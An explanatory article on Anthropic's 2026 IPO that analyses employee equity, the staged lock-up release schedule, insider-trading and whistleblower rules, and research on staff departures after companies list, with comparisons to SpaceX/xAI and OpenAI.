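Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and the stock opened at $111.50 the next day. It closed that day at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*) and fell to $88.30 by the close on 20 November (MarketWatch, 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*). By then, a share bought at the opening price had lost 21% of its value, while one bought at the offer price was still up 6%.

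Reported valuations for the first day range from $1.27 trillion to more than $2 trillion, partly because they are based on different share counts. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the offering, worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The headline figure of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so it appears to include shares the company may have to issue later, such as those promised to staff.

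Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, according to Anthropic, for just under $2 billion. The seven co-founders made nearly $2 billion from the IPO, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026), so they probably sold almost all of those shares, about 1.4% of their stock. Other employees had to wait until trading began to sell, which may have helped them, since anyone who sold at the first day's closing price received $14 a share more than the offer price.

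### Where does the $232 billion estimate come from?

Anthropic's employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity at the offer price, an average of roughly $44 million across about 5,300 people, according to Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows how to calculate this figure from the final prospectus.

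| | Number of shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 1.774 billion | $147.3 billion |
| RSUs | 1.027 billion | $85.2 billion |
| Total | 2.801 billion | $232.5 billion |
| Cost of exercising the options | – | $5.2 billion |

The estimate includes a lot of equity that employees have not yet earned. None of the RSUs in the table had met their service condition on 19 November, so employees would have forfeited 37% of the total if they had all resigned that day. Some of the options had probably not vested either. Former employees may hold some of the vested options, and if so, dividing the total by the number of current staff overstates the average. The estimate is also before tax.

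The estimate omits shares that staff already owned outright, including any from fully vested RSUs. The lock-up terms give a rough idea of how many there were. They let current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders sell up to 10% of the group's holdings, or 315 million shares, on the first day. The group therefore held about 3.15 billion shares, options and RSUs. Subtracting the 2.8 billion in the table leaves around 350 million shares, worth $29 billion at the offer price.

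The mean of $44 million is also a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because a few hundred people hold most of the equity. Cameron cites model-based estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million. If those estimates are right, about half the staff had less than $10 million, and the median was probably near $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean.

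If the 2,500 employees with less than $10 million average $5 million each, and the 2,200 with between $10 million and $100 million average $30 million, those two groups would together hold $78.5 billion. The other 600 people, 11% of the staff, would hold about $154 billion, or two-thirds of the total.

Other estimates of the distribution differ. Fore cites a CNBC figure of at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* gives a range of $10 million to $35 million for people hired in the past two years. That range is hard to reconcile with Hill.com's figures, in which only about half of Anthropic's staff have more than $10 million, because most of the staff joined recently. The prospectus does not show how the awards are divided among employees, so all these estimates depend on assumptions.

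### When can employees sell?

A conventional lock-up bars existing holders from selling for about 180 days and then ends all at once, but Anthropic's releases shares in stages over about a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists the early release dates as 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date. MarketWatch gives the number of shares in each release.

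| Date | Shares that become saleable | Running total, including the offering |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 1.127 billion sold in the offering | 1.13 billion |
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million held by staff, former staff and non-founder insiders | 1.44 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million | 1.75 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million | 2.40 billion |
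| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million | 2.75 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | About 1.7 billion | About 4.5 billion |
| After later earnings reports | The rest, in stages | All |

Employees benefit mainly from the first release and the one after the annual results. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after those results. The four releases in between include Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, and probably benefit mainly outside investors and partners. If the 35% applies to the same 3.15 billion shares, options and RSUs as the first release, staff and former staff hold about 1.1 billion of the 1.7 billion shares released after the results.

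Even the first release, of 315 million shares, was worth about $31 billion at the first day's closing price. That is more than twice what employees and early investors of OpenAI and Anthropic together had sold privately in the previous five years. It is unknown how many of these shares the holders sold. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but that total may count many shares more than once.

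For example, an engineer might have 500,000 vested options with an exercise price of $2.91, the average at Anthropic. At $83 a share, these would be worth about $40 million, close to the mean, after subtracting the exercise price. On the first day, the engineer exercises 50,000 options and sells the shares at $97.17, which leaves $2.8 million in cash after the exercise price and 40% tax. By the next evening, the other 450,000 options have lost $4 million in value. The engineer could not have sold them in time and may have to wait months for the next chance.

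More sellers could also push the price down before employees can sell the rest of their shares. MarketWatch warned that the number of shares available to sell would more than double in 76 days, and the venture investor Jack Selby told Bloomberg that expiring lock-ups could contribute to a wider market fall. But the timetable is public, so the price probably already reflects some of these sales. It should fall on a release date only if holders sell more than investors expected.

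### What does the company still control?

Anthropic chose the timetable with its banks, so the listing did not give employees control over it. In August, the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. But after publishing the terms, it could no longer decide before each sale who could take part. Former and current employees are in the same group for the first release, so a critic who has left should be able to sell on the same date as someone who stayed.

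Employees who resign can therefore still sell their shares on the same release dates. The lock-up delays money that might help someone leave, but it gives them no reason to stay until a release date. Unvested equity does give employees a reason to stay. The RSUs that had not met their service condition on the first day of trading were worth $85 billion at the offer price, an average of $16 million per current employee. Anthropic can still strengthen this incentive with new grants, or end it for one person by dismissing them.

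The listing also makes it easier for employees to keep the value of their vested options after resigning. Once a lock-up ends, they can ask a broker to exercise the options and sell enough of the shares to cover the exercise price and the tax. Someone who resigns before then may still have to pay these costs themselves if their options expire soon after they leave.

#### Trading on inside information

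US law forbids employees to trade on important information that their company has not made public. At an AI lab, this could include the results of a training run, a large new contract or a serious security failure. Listed companies usually let staff trade only during set periods, which open shortly after an earnings report, when investors have the latest figures. They can close these periods early if something important happens. Anthropic's largest release of staff shares is similarly timed, coming on the second full trading day after the annual results.

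Employees can avoid some of these restrictions with a preset selling plan, called a 10b5-1 plan after the rule that allows it. They instruct a broker to sell certain amounts on certain dates or at certain prices. They must set up the plan when they have no inside information, then wait at least 30 days before the first sale, or at least 90 if they are directors or officers. The sales can then continue even if they later learn inside information.

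Insider trading rules can cause a whistleblower to lose money. Suppose a researcher discovers a dangerous flaw in a model, and investors would sell if they knew. The researcher generally cannot sell shares before warning the public, because that would be trading on inside information. Without a preset trading plan, they must keep their shares and lose money if the warning lowers the price.

A listing gives whistleblowers more legal protection. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected employees of listed companies from retaliation when they report suspected securities fraud. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, EconoTimes noted. If a listed lab misled investors about such measures, an employee who reported it might be protected. The law would not cover an honest disagreement about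 whether a model is safe.

### Would a market price change a staff revolt?

During OpenAI's dispute in November 2023, employees had to guess what their units would be worth without Sam Altman. If a listed lab dismissed its chief executive, everyone would see the effect on the share price within minutes. Either side could then use the price to rebut the other, whether directors were claiming that investors didn't mind or staff were claiming that their stakes had become worthless.

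Even so, the price would be an imperfect guide, because it would partly reflect the chance that the board gives in. Suppose the stock was worth $88 before the chief executive's dismissal and falls to $70 the same day. If investors see an even chance that the chief executive will return and the price will recover to $88, then $70 implies a value of $52 under new leaders. A threat to leave depends on that $52 value, which nobody can observe directly.

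A listing would also remove one source of pressure on the board, because a listed company has thousands of possible buyers and no single investor could hold up employees' sales, as Thrive Capital reportedly did in 2023. Employees with enough saleable stock might have less reason to panic during a dispute, as they could sell later at a lower price instead of losing everything. They might not be able to sell while the dispute lasted, because many would have inside information about it.

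### What happened to staff at other companies that listed?

The effect of a listing on a company's staff is hard to measure because companies choose when to list. If a company goes public after its best inventions, for instance, the listing may be wrongly blamed for a later decline. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein addressed this problem by comparing US companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one but withdrew and stayed private.

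Companies that withdraw their filings could also be weaker in other ways. To estimate the effect of listing separately from the quality of the company, Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw, but it is unlikely to affect the quality of its research several years later.

Going public did not clearly change how many patents companies produced, but their new patents received about 40% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of a patent's importance. Skilled inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought other businesses for their technology. Going public therefore changed how companies obtained new ideas, and the drop in the quality of their own research overstates how much innovation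 they lost.

One explanation is that managers of listed companies avoid risky projects because they fear losing their jobs if the share price falls. Consistent with this, Bernstein found a smaller effect where managers' positions were more secure. Anthropic's founders control most general votes through a special share, which might protect its research in the same way. Patents are a poor measure of work at AI labs, which publish some of their best ideas and keep others secret.

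*Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), by Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie, used US Census records that link workers to their employers to examine where employees go. Like Bernstein, it accounted for companies choosing whether to list. A successful IPO led more employees to leave for start-ups. Departures to established companies did not change, so general dissatisfaction does not explain the rise in turnover.

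Babina and colleagues found evidence that new wealth was part of the reason. An employee who has sold some stock can accept a lower salary, survive the failure of a start-up or invest in one. This supports the savings hypothesis, that cash makes people more independent of their employer, though the evidence is about their choice of job rather than their willingness to criticise.

The effect could be stronger at an AI lab, where the sums are far larger and investors are eager to fund former staff such as David Silver. But a researcher who wants to train the most advanced models needs more computing power than even a rich individual can buy, so may prefer to stay at a large lab.

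### Will employees leave Anthropic?

*Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* (Palazzolo) raised the possibility of mass departures on the morning trading began. Dario Amodei had reportedly worried that sudden wealth could distract staff from the company's safety mission (Kanchwala, *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a divide among groups within the company, including effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls".

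Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing lists its dependence on key staff as a risk. That is weak evidence that staff are leaving in large numbers, because companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits. None of these accounts gives a number of departures, and two weeks of trading would be too short a period to judge by anyway.

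Most Anthropic employees have not worked there long enough to keep much equity if they leave. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated the median length of service at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Jacob Coxon left in September, before any of his equity had vested, so Anthropic apparently still makes new hires wait for their first shares to vest. If that wait is a year, more than half the staff had no vested equity on the day of the listing and would have lost all of their equity by resigning.

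Long-serving employees are more likely to leave after a listing. Someone with $100 million in vested stock can sell about $10 million of it in the first release and another $35 million after the annual results (both before tax), which leaves little financial need for a salary. Research on option grants by Aldatmaz and colleagues also suggests that some people postpone leaving until their equity has vested, so departures may be concentrated among those who have already waited several years.

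The overall turnover rate could hide such losses. If 60 of the 600 richest employees left, Anthropic would lose only about 1% of its staff but 10% of the people who have probably been there longest and know its systems best. If people leave because share sales have given them cash, resignations should rise mainly after the annual results, when staff can sell much more of their stock. An earlier rise would need another explanation, such as the end of long preparations for the listing.

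New grants may also become less attractive. Employees who received options at an average of $2.91 have seen the share price rise about thirtyfold. For a recruit's RSUs to rise tenfold from $88.30, Anthropic would have to be worth about $16 trillion, assuming 18 billion shares, which is more than three times Apple's $5.12 trillion. People who want another chance at such a gain have a reason to join or found a start-up, but staying may suit those who prefer pay they can soon sell.

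### How do SpaceX and OpenAI compare?

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, both IPO records at the time. Anthropic later raised more money at a lower valuation. The Information described Anthropic's plan to let existing shareholders sell in its offering as a departure from SpaceX's approach, which suggests that SpaceX's offering consisted of new shares.

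xAI's employees gained a market for their equity five months before Anthropic's did, but in a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. If half of SpaceX's value came from AI and a mass resignation destroyed a third of that half, the share price would fall by about 17%. The same proportional loss at a company that only makes AI would cut the price by a third. SpaceX's stock therefore protects xAI's researchers better if their own lab fails, but their departure would also do less damage to other shareholders, which weakens a joint threat to leave.

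Anthropic listed before OpenAI, which had still not gone public by early December. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had described Anthropic as one of three American companies that could go public that year at more than $1 trillion. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, which lets it discuss the filing with the regulator before making its finances public. A confidential filing does not commit a company to a date, or to listing at all.

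Anthropic also kept bankers working on its IPO from working for OpenAI for six months, according to Reuters reporting carried by The Next Web. The restriction may have been meant to protect confidential information, since a banker who knew both companies' plans could help one at the other's expense. It probably made OpenAI's preparations less convenient, but large banks have many other staff, so it is unlikely to explain OpenAI's later listing by itself.

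The gap matters most for hiring. A researcher choosing between the two companies can now see a daily price for Anthropic stock, while the last reported price for OpenAI stock came from the company's own buyback in August. OpenAI employees also still need a tender offer to sell their shares. OpenAI could reduce this disadvantage by holding more tender offers or paying more in cash. But some candidates may prefer to receive OpenAI stock before a listing, as Anthropic's early employees did with theirs, even without knowing when they can sell it.
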